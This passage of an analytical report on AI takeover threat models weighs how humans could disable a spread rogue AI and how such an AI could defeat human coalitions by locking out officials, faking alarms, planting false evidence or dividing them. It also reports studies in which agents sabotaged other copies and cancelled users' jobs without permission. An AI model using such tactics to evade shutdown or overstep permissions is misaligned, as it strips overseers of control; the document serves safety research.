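The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, creating an electromagnetic pulse that damages power grids, communications and computers on the ground. Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much equipment this would disable without doing it. Buildings weaken the pulse, and a metal-sided building with no windows reduces its strength by a factor of ten. Large data centres may therefore protect the computers that the attack is meant to destroy.

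The attack would also take many weapons. Vermeer estimates that each detonation would strongly affect only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations, and covering all of it would take 1,500. Targeting only known data centres would take fewer, but a government could probably cut off their electricity instead.

Other nuclear powers would have to hold their fire, even though the attack would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war. The pulse would also have to harm the AI's plans more than humanity's efforts to survive. Vermeer doubts all these conditions could be met at once.

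#### Shutting down the internet

Shutting down the internet might keep the AI from spreading and stop its copies from working together, but it would not destroy the AI. Vermeer considered shutting down the internet by disrupting the system that routes traffic or the one that translates website names into numerical addresses, or by cutting physical connections.

To stop the routing, the United States would need to simultaneously control nearly all the companies that run the internet's backbone, and most of them are probably based abroad. The naming system looks easier to disable, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are based in the United States and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But names exist for people's convenience, so a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Many computers also keep local copies of the records.

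Cutting the physical connections would be more robust but much harder. The world has more than a thousand exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the ten or twenty largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private networks and connections within countries would still carry some.

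If the internet were shut down, hospitals, banks, power companies and armies would lose a system they rely on. Even a complete shutdown would leave every existing copy of the AI in place, and people would have to find and delete those copies without using the internet to coordinate the search.

#### Specialised AI

The third option is to release AI tools designed to fight the rogue AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would spread between computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, and hunter/killer AI, which would find and delete its copies. Both would need to break into systems the rogue AI already controlled and adapt when it fought back.

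A tool with enough independence to defeat a rogue AI might itself escape human control, while a strictly limited one might lose. Vermeer sees one important advantage for the human side, which is that the AI hunting the rogue could have entire data centres to itself, while the rogue might have to gather computing power from many different devices. He considers specialised AI more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative.

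#### What these options leave out

Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, so governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together before a crisis. But he considered only measures with global reach that one country could take at short notice. He left out cutting power to particular data centres, dividing up networks and deterring the AI. If thirty governments had agreed beforehand to shut down their own data centres, for instance, none of them would need to control a foreign company or detonate anything. His study is strong evidence that humans have no good emergency weapon against an AI that has already spread, but much weaker evidence about how hard it would be to stop one that hasn't.

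### Whether an attack hurts the AI more

Vermeer's condition that an electromagnetic pulse must harm the AI more than it harms humans applies to any attack on something that both sides use. To see what it requires, let H be the humans' strength and A the AI's. If an attack leaves humans with a fraction h of their strength and the AI with a fraction a, their relative strength changes from H/A to:

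(h × H) / (a × A)

The attack improves the humans' position only if h is greater than a. Suppose the two sides start out equally strong and the attack leaves the AI with 40% of its strength (a = 0.4) and humans with 30% (h = 0.3). The AI has lost more than half its strength, but humans are now three quarters as strong as the AI. In a contest with a decisiveness of m = 2, their chance of winning would fall from 50% to 36%.

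The answer can also change with time. Suppose that right after the attack the AI has 10% of its strength and humans have 30%. Humans are three times as strong and have a 90% chance of winning. Six months later, the AI has restored itself from backups and reached 60%, while humans, still repairing the power grid, have reached only 40%, so their chance of winning has fallen to 31%. The attack was worth making only if humans used those months to remove the remaining copies or take away the chips. Vermeer similarly warns that a pulse would be extremely counterproductive if the AI could recover from it, since humans would have crippled the infrastructure they needed to fight back.

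Relative strength isn't always the right standard, however. If the AI is about to finish a weapon that would kill everyone, an attack that delays the weapon by a year could be worthwhile even if it sets humans back by two. But the attack would only postpone the disaster unless humans used that year to remove the AI or prepare a defence against the weapon.

Humans do best by attacking things that the AI needs and they don't. Destroying a warehouse of AI chips would do little direct harm to a farming village, whereas destroying the power grid would harm it a great deal. The advantage of attacking such targets shrinks as people come to rely on AI, or if the AI moves onto ordinary computers that people use for other things.

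### How hard humans are to disable

An AI that still needed people to keep it running would also harm itself by attacking them.

In a 2025 RAND study, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined the most extreme case, human extinction. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to prove themselves wrong. They considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. Vermeer summarised the study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* for Scientific American.

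Nuclear war came closest to supporting the hypothesis. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, Vermeer and his colleagues expect that some people would survive, because there are so many people living in so many places. They could not rule out extinction by disease. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of diseases might come closer to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

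RAND researchers judged that industrial gases with a much stronger warming effect than carbon dioxide could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable, though it is unclear what part an AI would play. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their warning that a determined attacker might combine several methods, and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next.

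In all these scenarios, an AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help it, and a way to keep running after humans were gone. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. The study therefore makes causing extinction look very difficult, but not impossible.

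Critics replied that an AI would not have to kill everyone, or even most people, to take control. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 people in the Netherlands, and the Dutch army surrendered within a day. If an AI gained control in a similar way and wanted humans gone, it could take as long as it needed to kill everyone else. Critics also objected that a very intelligent AI might think of methods that the three researchers didn't.

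The reply leaves the study's findings about nuclear weapons and disease largely intact, because Vermeer and his colleagues were asking about extinction, not control. But it shows that the difficulty of causing human extinction is the wrong measure of whether a human coalition can check an AI, because the coalition stops working when its institutions do. Suppose two thousand officials and engineers could order or carry out a shutdown of a country's data centres. An AI that locked them out of their accounts for a day, or convinced them the alarm was false, would disable the coalition for that day without injuring anyone.

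The Dutch government escaped to London, people at home continued to resist, and Allied armies freed the country five years later. The coalition survived even though one member's institutions had been broken. An AI that took control everywhere would leave no outside allies to rescue anyone, but it would have to break many institutions at about the same time. People can also act without orders, so the staff of a power station might cut off a data centre even if their government had surrendered.

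### What a usable measure would contain

Killability depends on the attacker and their goal, so no single number can describe it. For example, the United States, unlike Belgium, could pressure nine of the organisations that run the internet's naming system. For a given attacker and goal, a usable measure would have five parts.

- The number and location of copies, including backups that aren't running.
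- The time to detect that something is wrong and identify the AI responsible.
- The time to disable each site once someone has decided to act.
- The time to rebuild what the attacker has disabled.
- The cost to the attacker, including the harm it does to itself.

The first four together determine whether an attack can succeed. If an attacker disables k sites a day and each takes R days to rebuild, the attacker can keep at most k × R sites down at once. For example, a coalition that disables 20 sites a day can keep at most 200 down if the AI needs 10 days to restore each one.

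Now suppose the AI starts at 10 sites and the number of sites doubles every three days until the coalition detects it. After that, the AI can restore old sites but not add new ones. The outcome then depends on when the coalition detects it.

| Detected after | Sites by then | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 40 | All down within 2 days |
| 12 days | 160 | All down within 8 days |
| 15 days | 320 | At least 120 always running |

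With three more days of delay, the coalition goes from stopping the AI completely to never stopping it. It could still win in the last case if it slowed rebuilding. If each site took 20 days to restore, the coalition could keep 400 sites disabled at once and would need only 16 days to stop all 320. Confiscating spare chips could therefore help as much as doubling the number of people disabling sites.

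How much an attack would harm humans determines whether the coalition should attempt it. If each site it shuts down also supplies computing to hospitals and banks, disabling 320 sites might do more harm to humans than to the AI. In that case, the coalition would fail Vermeer's test even though it could win the race.

AI companies could measure some of these quantities now. A company could tell its staff, without warning, to stop every running copy of one of its models, and record how long they took. It could then record how long another team took to restore the model from backups. The results would be a best case, since the model would not be resisting and the staff would know where to look.

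Detection is harder to test. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. Detection time also includes the time needed to work out who is responsible. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants advising the US president on a cyber attack by rogue AI agents found that they needed to attribute the attack properly to shape an international response. Officials might also disagree about what to do.

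Once a model's weights have leaked, it may be impossible to determine how many copies exist. Investigators can count the copies they find, but that gives only a minimum. They could use the number of untracked chips to estimate how many more could be running. If 80,000 chips were unaccounted for and each copy needed eight, at most 10,000 copies could be running on them. This limit would be useful even if investigators never found the stored copies, since a copy that isn't running poses no immediate danger.

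The same five parts apply to a human institution. One would count the people and offices that could each carry out a shutdown if the others were out of action, instead of counting copies. The time to rebuild would be the time needed to appoint and brief replacements, and the AI's losses would include the human work it could no longer use. A government could test its own resilience by holding an exercise in which the usual decision-makers can't be reached and their email can't be trusted. If only three people know how to shut down the country's largest data centre and training a fourth takes a month, the government is easy to disable for this purpose, regardless of how many citizens would survive a war.

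## Coordination capacity and who belongs to each side

Even if enough officials know how to shut down a country's data centres, they still have to agree to do it, and other countries, companies and AI systems may have to act at the same time. Estimating each side's coordination capacity requires first deciding who belongs to that side, and this decision alone can change which side is stronger.

### Drawing the sides

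Suppose that all humans together have a strength of 100 units and that three companies run AI systems with strengths of 80, 60 and 40. If strengths add up, the balance depends on who joins whom.

| Humans' side | Other side | Strengths |
|---|---|---|
| All humans | All three AIs | 100 to 180 |
| All humans and the two weaker AIs | The strongest AI | 200 to 80 |
| 70% of humans and the middle AI | 30% of humans, the strongest AI and the weakest AI | 130 to 150 |

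Each party's strength is the same in every row, but the human side's strength ranges from about half its opponent's to two and a half times its opponent's. People who expect an overwhelming AI advantage often have the first row in mind, and people who expect a coalition to restrain any AI often have the second in mind. The third may be the most realistic, because AI systems work for competing companies and governments, and a power-seeking AI would look for human allies.

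The humans' 100 units may also include machines that an AI controls. If 20 of those units are drones flown by the strongest AI, they would probably fight for the AI. The advantage in the second row would then shrink from 200 against 80 to 180 against 100.

### Would rival AIs check one another?

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*) argues that competition among AIs makes a takeover by any one of them unlikely. He compares AI with wealth among individuals, power among nations and revenue among businesses, which are all very unequal but rarely leave one holder with more than about 80% of the total. He adds that even an AI that could win a war might do better by trading, because wars are wasteful and risky. He puts the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover within fifty years at perhaps 10%.

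The argument fails if the AIs act as one, so Barnett gives several reasons to doubt that they will. Companies train different models and adapt them for different uses. Even identical copies might each care about their own situation. The ability to coordinate should also improve gradually, so people would see power becoming concentrated and could respond. He takes more seriously the possibility that AIs will unite over a shared grievance, such as having no legal rights, and suggests giving them rights to weaken that motive.

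One reply is that the comparisons leave out the least comforting one, between species, where humans have nearly all the power and gorillas survive only where people let them. An AI could also win with less than 80% of the world's power, as long as it had more than its opponents actually used against it. And people may see a danger coming without doing much about it, as they have with climate change.

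The AIs might also side with one another. Three AIs with nothing else in common could share an interest in ending humans' ability to switch them off. They might even remain rivals and still make deals that harm humans. Russia, Prussia and Austria were wary of one another in 1772, and a balance of power protected them from each other. They still agreed to each take a piece of Poland, and by 1795 they had taken all of it.

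Barnett expects AIs to bargain within a legal system that descends from ours, and so expects humans to keep much of their property even if they have little power. Critics answer that those with the means of force have often taken what they wanted. Barnett's argument is therefore stronger against a takeover by one AI than against humans losing control to many AIs.

It is also uncertain whether AIs would defend humans against other AIs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that there is currently no evidence of any agent trying to report or stop a misbehaving swarm of AI agents. Even a willing defender would have to be ready in time. If the leading AI needs five months to prepare an attack and a rival needs one month to prepare a defence, the rival can protect itself if it is three months behind, but not if it is six months behind.

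### Participation, speed and defection

Once the sides are clear, coordination capacity depends on how many members take part, how fast they agree and how many defect.

Under Lanchester's square law, the strength of a side with B members of ability b is bB². If only a fraction f of them take part, it becomes:

b(fB)² = f² × bB²

Halving participation (f = 0.5) therefore cuts strength to a quarter, and 10% participation leaves only 1% of it. Under the linear law, the same participation rates would leave a half and a tenth. A large coalition gains the most from its size under the square law, but it also loses the most when few of its members participate.

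How quickly a coalition can act depends partly on its rules for making decisions. Suppose ten governments each have a 90% chance of approving a shutdown within a week. If all ten must approve, the chance of acting that week is about 35%. If seven are enough, the chance is about 99%. This assumes they decide independently. Governments that watch one another might all wait for someone else to go first, or all follow the first one that acts.

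A member who defects can do more harm than one who stays away. If 20 members of a 100-member coalition stay away, 80 remain. If those 20 instead join an opponent as strong as 100 members, the coalition still shrinks to 80, but the opponent grows to 120. The coalition is then two thirds as strong as its opponent under the linear law and 44% as strong under the square law.

Governments can easily promise to join a coalition and then not act, so asking them whether they would join is a poor way to estimate its membership or its capacity to coordinate. A timed drill in which they actually disconnected a few data centres would be better evidence, and their behaviour while an AI was offering some of them a deal would be better still.

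### How human coalitions form

Current participation may be a poor guide to future participation, because alliances can form very suddenly. Gavrilets and colleagues model how this can happen in *Dynamics of alliance formation and the egalitarian revolution*. In the model, individuals of very different strengths repeatedly fight. Others who notice a fight may join in without calculating whether it is worthwhile, and they are more likely to help someone they like. The square law gives larger groups an advantage. Afterwards, those who won together like each other more and those who fought each other like each other less, but these feelings fade with time.

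A small increase in a group's size, or in its members' chance of noticing a fight, can be enough for at least one alliance to form where there were none, with members who always support each other. If newcomers also inherit the friendships of a parent or role model, the whole group can become a single alliance within several generations. Its members do about equally well even though some are stronger than others.

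The shift can also reverse. In some runs, the alliance fell apart soon after it absorbed the last outsider, because its members had only one another left to fight. A hostile AI might hold a human coalition together by being the outsider. But Gavrilets and colleagues warn against applying the model to people today, who, unlike the model's agents, weigh the costs and benefits of joining. They also assume the square law, so the model is not evidence that large alliances have the advantage the law gives them.

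Nor does their model include the work of keeping a large alliance together. Calmettes and Weiss (2017), in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, assume that members maintain a coalition by gossiping, which takes time. They add up the members' strengths and multiply the total by:

γ / (1 + (N/K)^h)

Here N is the number of members, γ is how well they can use language to organise, and h is how steeply the effort of organising rises. K is the size at which that effort has halved the coalition's strength. It is set at 150, a rough estimate of how many people can keep up with one another through gossip. If γ = 1, h = 2 and each member has a strength of 1, then 150 members have a combined strength of 75. With 300 members it falls to 60, and with 1,500 it falls to about 15.

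In a band with 15 men, this cost hardly matters. Once language was good enough, the band switched abruptly from rule by the strongest man to a coalition of everyone. But when Calmettes and Weiss simulated 1,500 people with a cost that rose steeply, the population split into about ten coalitions of 150.

Modern institutions can organise far more people than gossip can, because a soldier can follow orders from a general she has never met. The formula doesn't account for this, so taken literally it would rule out a coalition of eight billion people. The coalition that checks an AI might have only a few dozen governments and companies as members, few enough to meet in one room. Each member would then have to get its own people to cooperate.

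Calmettes and Weiss also allowed for free riders by giving each possible coalition a random score between 0 and 1 for how fully its members cooperate. The switch to equality still happened, at a slightly higher level of language, but the coalition that took over always scored above 0.95. The simulation found such cooperative coalitions by trying many combinations, which humans facing an AI might not have time to do.

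### Divide and conquer

In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) ask why people who share a threat so often fail to unite against it. Their model has people on both sides. One movement wants AI to assist workers without replacing them, and the other wants no such restriction.

The second movement is s times as strong as the first. The first is divided into m equal parts and the second into n, and one part from each side meets in each battle. The first movement wins a battle with probability:

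p = 1 / (1 + sm/n)

A side wins the whole conflict if it gets n battles ahead and loses if it falls m battles behind. The table gives that side's chance of winning the conflict when its opponent is divided into ten parts.

| First movement | Opponent 4 times as strong | Opponent half as strong |
|---|---|---|
| United | 60% | 95% |
| In 2 parts | 39% | 99% |
| In 5 parts | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best against a sufficiently strong opponent. Dividing helps slightly against a weak one, because a movement in several parts can survive more defeats. The 60% in the table also depends on the opponent being divided. If the opponent unites as well, the chance falls to 20%. An estimate of human coordination is therefore of little use without a similar estimate for the AIs.

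In the model, uniting costs each member something now and pays off only if the movement wins, and any member can veto it. Park and Tegmark describe five kinds of member who would hold back:

- Myopic members care too little about the future.
- Naive members underestimate how much defeat would hurt them.
- Collaborationists expect to gain if the other side wins.
- Defeatists think the other side is so strong that unity would make no difference.
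- Complacent members think it is so weak that they don't need unity.

Suppose victory is worth 100 units to a member, who would lose 10 by uniting two halves of the movement. If the opponent is four times as strong, unity raises the chance of winning by 21 percentage points, which is worth 21 units, so the member should agree. A defeatist who believes the opponent is forty times as strong refuses because the chance of winning seems practically zero either way. A complacent member who believes the opponent is half as strong refuses because victory seems almost certain without unity.

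Estimates of the power asymmetry could change the asymmetry itself. An AI could try to weaken a coalition by persuading some members that the AI is harmless and others that nobody can beat it.

Park and Tegmark support their model with historical cases. For example, packaging companies created Keep America Beautiful, a campaign that blamed litter on the people who dropped it, and so drew some environmentalists' attention away from the companies' role in producing waste. Such cases illustrate how a movement can split, but they can't show how often this happens, because Park and Tegmark chose cases that fit their model.

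### When nobody knows whom to blame

Coalition members who are all willing to act may still disagree about whom to act against. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, four groups of 11 to 14 people, mostly analysts and current or former officials, played the president's national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyber attack on vehicles, drones, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world.

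The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while working closely with it.

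Suppose that the United States and China each supply a quarter of humanity's forces. If they spend the first week preparing to fight each other, half of humanity's forces are unavailable against the AI, and under the square law the remaining half is only a quarter as strong as the whole. An AI could set the two countries against each other by planting false evidence.

The players also identified steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Governments could agree on these in advance. The exercise provides no evidence of how long it would take to find the culprit, because RAND wrote the answer into the scenario. All the players took the roles of American officials, so nobody had to decide how China would react to the accusation.

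### Teams of AI agents

AI systems have trouble coordinating too. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, comparing single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model. In each team, one copy was the manager and divided the work among eight coders.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose. When Mythos Preview, the most capable model, worked in teams, the share of cases its programs caught was 59 percentage points lower than when it worked alone. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

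A second task was to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model's behavior alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor predictor of how its teams will behave on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage in the sepsis task, but the link was weaker in the news task. Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and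 have the manager write down what safety required.

These teams finished their programs but neglected an aim that no single agent was responsible for. A population of AI copies might likewise fail to pursue an aim they all shared, at least until one copy took charge. This also matters for humans who plan to use AI agents as guards, since eight agents may watch less carefully than one.

#### One agent for each user

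Rival AIs are more like the agents in a second study, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), where each agent worked for a different person. *Worse Together* compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams of agents that could message each other, across 77 scenarios in which several users shared a limited resource, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget.

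When the agents shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result and the coordinator achieved 64%. Participation fell sharply in larger teams. In teams of four, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents ever did anything, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did, so the number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. For GPT-5.6-sol, participation fell from 82% to 25%, so the number of active agents rose only from about 3.3 to 4. The larger teams also had different jobs to do, which may explain some of the drop.

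Some agents did act, but against each other. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and the Chinese model Qwen stopped or cut back other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while agents running on Opus 5 never did.

In another setting, agents placed group food orders and made bookings. A user's special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it before ordering only 47 to 67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts and blocked the agent from ordering until it had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when they were rerun without the block.

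Such simple remedies suggest that the poor results came more from how people set up the teams than from any lasting limit on AI. Teams with a lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first did better than the coordinator with four or eight users. But a lead told to maximise the group's result needs members willing to follow it, and rival AIs with incompatible goals might refuse to.

#### Dozens of agents and one theorem

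The best evidence that many agents can work well together comes from mathematics. Anthropic reported that dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in 2026. They wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the final proof used 29,500 intermediate theorems. People occasionally suggested priorities, but Anthropic says they wrote none of the mathematics beyond one line stating the goal.

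The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform with a shared map of the theorems and their dependencies. Each agent could use the map to choose something useful to prove without discussing it with all the others.

Software can divide up in a similar way. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler for about $20,000. A compiler is a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run.

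These projects had advantages that a fight with humans would lack. Lean rejects faulty proofs, so an agent can build on another agent's theorem without having to trust that agent. A theorem also stays proved while the agents work on the next one. An AI population planning a takeover would have no such checker for a claim that a guard was asleep, and people would be trying to undo its work. The proof is therefore strong evidence that AIs can coordinate on work they can divide and check, such as searching software for flaws, but weaker evidence about how they would coordinate in a long conflict.

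All these results may soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that today's teams of agents, which rely mostly on clever written instructions, won't last. If developers train agents for teamwork, as the title predicts, participation could improve a great deal even if no agent gets better at working alone.

### Copies of one model

Copies of one model might be natural allies, since they know the same things and tend to approach a problem in the same way. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments that partly support this idea. When 30 agents running on the same model started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their first piece of work the same name. In a simulated market, three to eight AI sellers quickly agreed on minimum prices. Even when they couldn't message each other,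 they matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

Copies of one AI that act alike need less communication to coordinate. If humans cut the links between data centres, each copy could still work out what the others would probably do, whereas human commanders who were cut off from each other would have to find another way to talk.

But similar thinking doesn't guarantee a common goal. Anthropic told three copies of one model to each convert the same program into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. They locked each other out of the computer, shut down each other's programs and disguised hostile code as another copy's work, much like the false evidence that could have misled RAND's players. This supports Barnett's view that copies needn't be allies. In some runs, though, the copies worked out what was happening and made peace. The newer model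 Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, whereas in most runs with two older models, the conflict ended by force or was never settled.

Copies can also fail to share what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, with the decisive facts split among them. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose the better option. Groups of Mythos 5 chose it about 85% of the time, and groups of other models did so 17 to 36% of the time.

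When copies do act alike, they also make the same mistakes. Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, and the agents flooded it with requests. Each agent's plan might have worked if the others hadn't made the same one. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

A shared flaw makes the outcome of an attack much less predictable. Suppose a trick has a 10% chance of disabling any given AI. It would disable about 100 out of 1,000 unrelated AIs. If the 1,000 AIs were identical copies in the same situation, it would have a 10% chance of disabling all of them and a 90% chance of disabling none. Humans with their own copy of the model could try tricks in private until they found one that worked. An AI trying to get past guards that were all copies of one model could do the same.

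## Combining several measures into one estimate

Even good estimates of fighting strength, economic leverage, killability and coordination capacity have to be combined to judge which side is stronger, and the answer can depend entirely on the method. Suppose an AI has the following scores, on a scale where humans acting together score 1 on every measure.

| Dimension | AI's score |
|---|---|
| Cyber attack | 10 |
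| Persuasion | 3 |
| Physical production | 0.1 |
| Robustness (how hard it is to disable) | 0.5 |

The arithmetic mean of these scores is 3.4, which makes the AI look more than three times as strong as humanity. The geometric mean (the fourth root of their product) is about 1.1, which makes the two sides look nearly even. The minimum is 0.1, which makes humans look ten times as strong as the AI. If we treat each result as the AI's relative strength in a contest with m = 2, its chance of winning is 92%, 55% or 1%, respectively.

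### What each rule assumes

When we take the arithmetic mean, we assume that one strength can replace another at a fixed rate. An AI that scored 13.6 in cyber attack and zero in everything else would also average 3.4, even though anyone could switch it off.

The result also depends on which side we set to 1. With humans set to 1, the AI averages 3.4 times their strength. If we set the AI to 1 instead, humans score 0.1 in cyber attack, 0.33 in persuasion, 10 in production and 2 in robustness, so they average 3.1 times the AI's strength. We can avoid this contradiction by averaging each side's share of their combined strength. The AI's share is 10/11 in cyber attack, 3/4 in persuasion, 1/11 in production and 1/3 in robustness, for an average of 52%.

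With a geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving another, and the answers are consistent whichever side's scores we set to 1. But a single zero makes the result zero, so using it means treating every dimension as indispensable. That may be right for robustness, but an AI that couldn't persuade anybody might still win by force.

Using the minimum of the measures assumes that strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. This is true of a chip factory that stops when its repairers leave, but not of an AI that can persuade people to build what it needs, because its persuasion makes up for its weak production.

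Economists use a formula that covers all three rules to describe how easily one input can replace another:

M = ((x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + x₃^ρ + x₄^ρ) / 4)^(1/ρ)

Here the x's are the four scores, and a lower ρ means that substitution is harder. A ρ of 1 gives the arithmetic mean, values near 0 give the geometric mean, and very negative values approach the minimum. The AI in the example scores 1.11 when ρ is near 0 and 0.95 when ρ is −0.1. These two values of ρ put different sides ahead, but nobody could measure how well persuasion substitutes for robots precisely enough to tell them apart.

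The choice of dimensions can also change the estimate. If we split cyber attack into finding flaws and exploiting them, and score the AI 10 on each, the geometric mean rises to 1.7. If we instead split production into making robots and making chips, and score the AI 0.1 on each, the mean falls to 0.7.

A more realistic rule would start from the ways the AI could win. Suppose it could either lock people out of their networks and persuade officials to stand down, or build an army of robots. A plan fails if any part of it fails, so the lowest score among its parts is a reasonable score for the whole plan. The first plan then scores 3 and the second 0.1. The AI needs only one plan to work, so its overall score is the higher of the two, 3. However, humans can choose their plan too. If they strike first at the AI's data centres, what matters most is its robustness, which scores only 0.5. The result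 then depends on who moves first, which none of the four scores measures.

### Requiring a lead on every dimension

A more cautious approach is to call one side stronger only if it leads on every dimension. Neither side does in the example. The AI would have to raise its production more than tenfold and more than double its robustness to count as stronger. When this approach gives an answer, neither changing the weights nor switching between the three rules above can overturn it.

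The approach also requires less of the data. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that, unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI capability has equal steps. One more point on a benchmark could be a trivial improvement or an enormous one, though a higher score usually still means a better model.

If Lewis is right, the sizes of the four scores are partly arbitrary. Another researcher might measure production on a scale where the AI gets 0.01 instead of 0.1. The geometric mean would then fall from 1.1 to 0.6, which would put humans ahead overall instead of the AI. But humans are ahead in production on both scales.

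However, this approach often gives no answer. If each side were equally likely to lead on any dimension, and the dimensions were independent, one side would lead on all four only 12.5% of the time. With ten dimensions, that would happen 0.2% of the time. Real strengths tend to go together, which makes an answer more likely. But an AI that scored 1,000 on three dimensions and 0.9 on the fourth would still not count as stronger, and most people would want a warning well before an AI reached those scores.

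### The record of national power indices

Political scientists have combined measures of national power for decades, and they can check the results against disputes that countries won or lost. Their standard measure is the Composite Index of National Capability, which J. David Singer and his colleagues developed for the Correlates of War project. It averages a country's share of the world total for six things:

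CINC = (population + urban population + iron and steel production + energy consumption + military spending + military personnel) / 6

A country with 12% of the world's people, 9% of its city dwellers, 15% of its steel, 12% of its energy use, 6% of its military spending and 6% of its soldiers would score 10%.

Because the index is an arithmetic mean, a huge population can make up for a weak army. Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that such measures overrate large, poor countries because they count a country's resources without subtracting what it must spend on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. He proposes multiplying GDP by GDP per person, using the second factor as a rough proxy for how efficiently a country turns its resources into power.

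The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that China's economy in 1870 was nearly twice the size of Britain's, but that income per person was about six times as high in Britain. Beckley's formula therefore scores Britain about three times as high as China, which Britain had already defeated in two wars.

The formula is the same as GDP squared divided by population, so for a given GDP, a larger population lowers a country's score. The Composite Index instead counts population as a strength twice, so a larger population raises the score.

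Beckley compared the measures on long rivalries, such as those between Britain and China and between Germany and Russia, and on the results of many wars and lesser disputes. His formula matched the course of the rivalries better than the Composite Index did, and it identified the winners of conflicts somewhat more often. Much of the evidence comes from cases in which a populous, poor country faced a smaller, richer one, where the two measures differ most.

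In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel tested how well the usual measure of relative power predicts whether a military dispute will end in victory for one side, victory for the other, or stalemate. The measure is one country's Composite Index score divided by the sum of both countries' scores. Most disputes end in stalemate, so guessing "stalemate" every time works fairly well. Carroll and Kenkel found that the measure is barely better than that.

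They then trained machine-learning models on the same six components for both countries to find the best way to combine them. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations scores give the probability of each result for a particular pair of countries. These scores improved on guessing by about ten times as much as the equal-weighted average did, so the average had missed much of the information in the data. But the larger improvement can still be modest. If the average removed 1% of the error in a simple guess, a measure ten times better would leave about 90% of it.

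#### Why the weights do not carry over to AI

Carroll and Kenkel's models were trained only on data about states, so they may not give reliable estimates for an AI. Every state has people, territory and some kind of economy, and these tend to grow together. An AI could be the best in the world at cyber attack with no population, steel or soldiers. If it used 1% of the world's energy and had nothing else that the Composite Index counts, its score would be 0.17%, however dangerous it was. A machine-learning model could give almost any answer for such an AI, because its training data would contain nothing similar.

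Past disputes are also a biased sample, because when one side is obviously much stronger, the other often gives in before a dispute starts. The record therefore has too few cases of overwhelming advantage, the situation people worry about most with AI.

The weights also go out of date. Steel production was a good indicator of a country's ability to build battleships, but it is a poor one of its ability to design a computer virus. And because a state that loses a dispute usually survives to try again, weights that predict who gives up a border province may be wrong for predicting who permanently loses control.

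### METR's time horizon

With no disputes to learn from, researchers often use a general measure of AI capability as a stand-in for the AI's strength. The best known is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI should succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. METR gives an AI many tasks and fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

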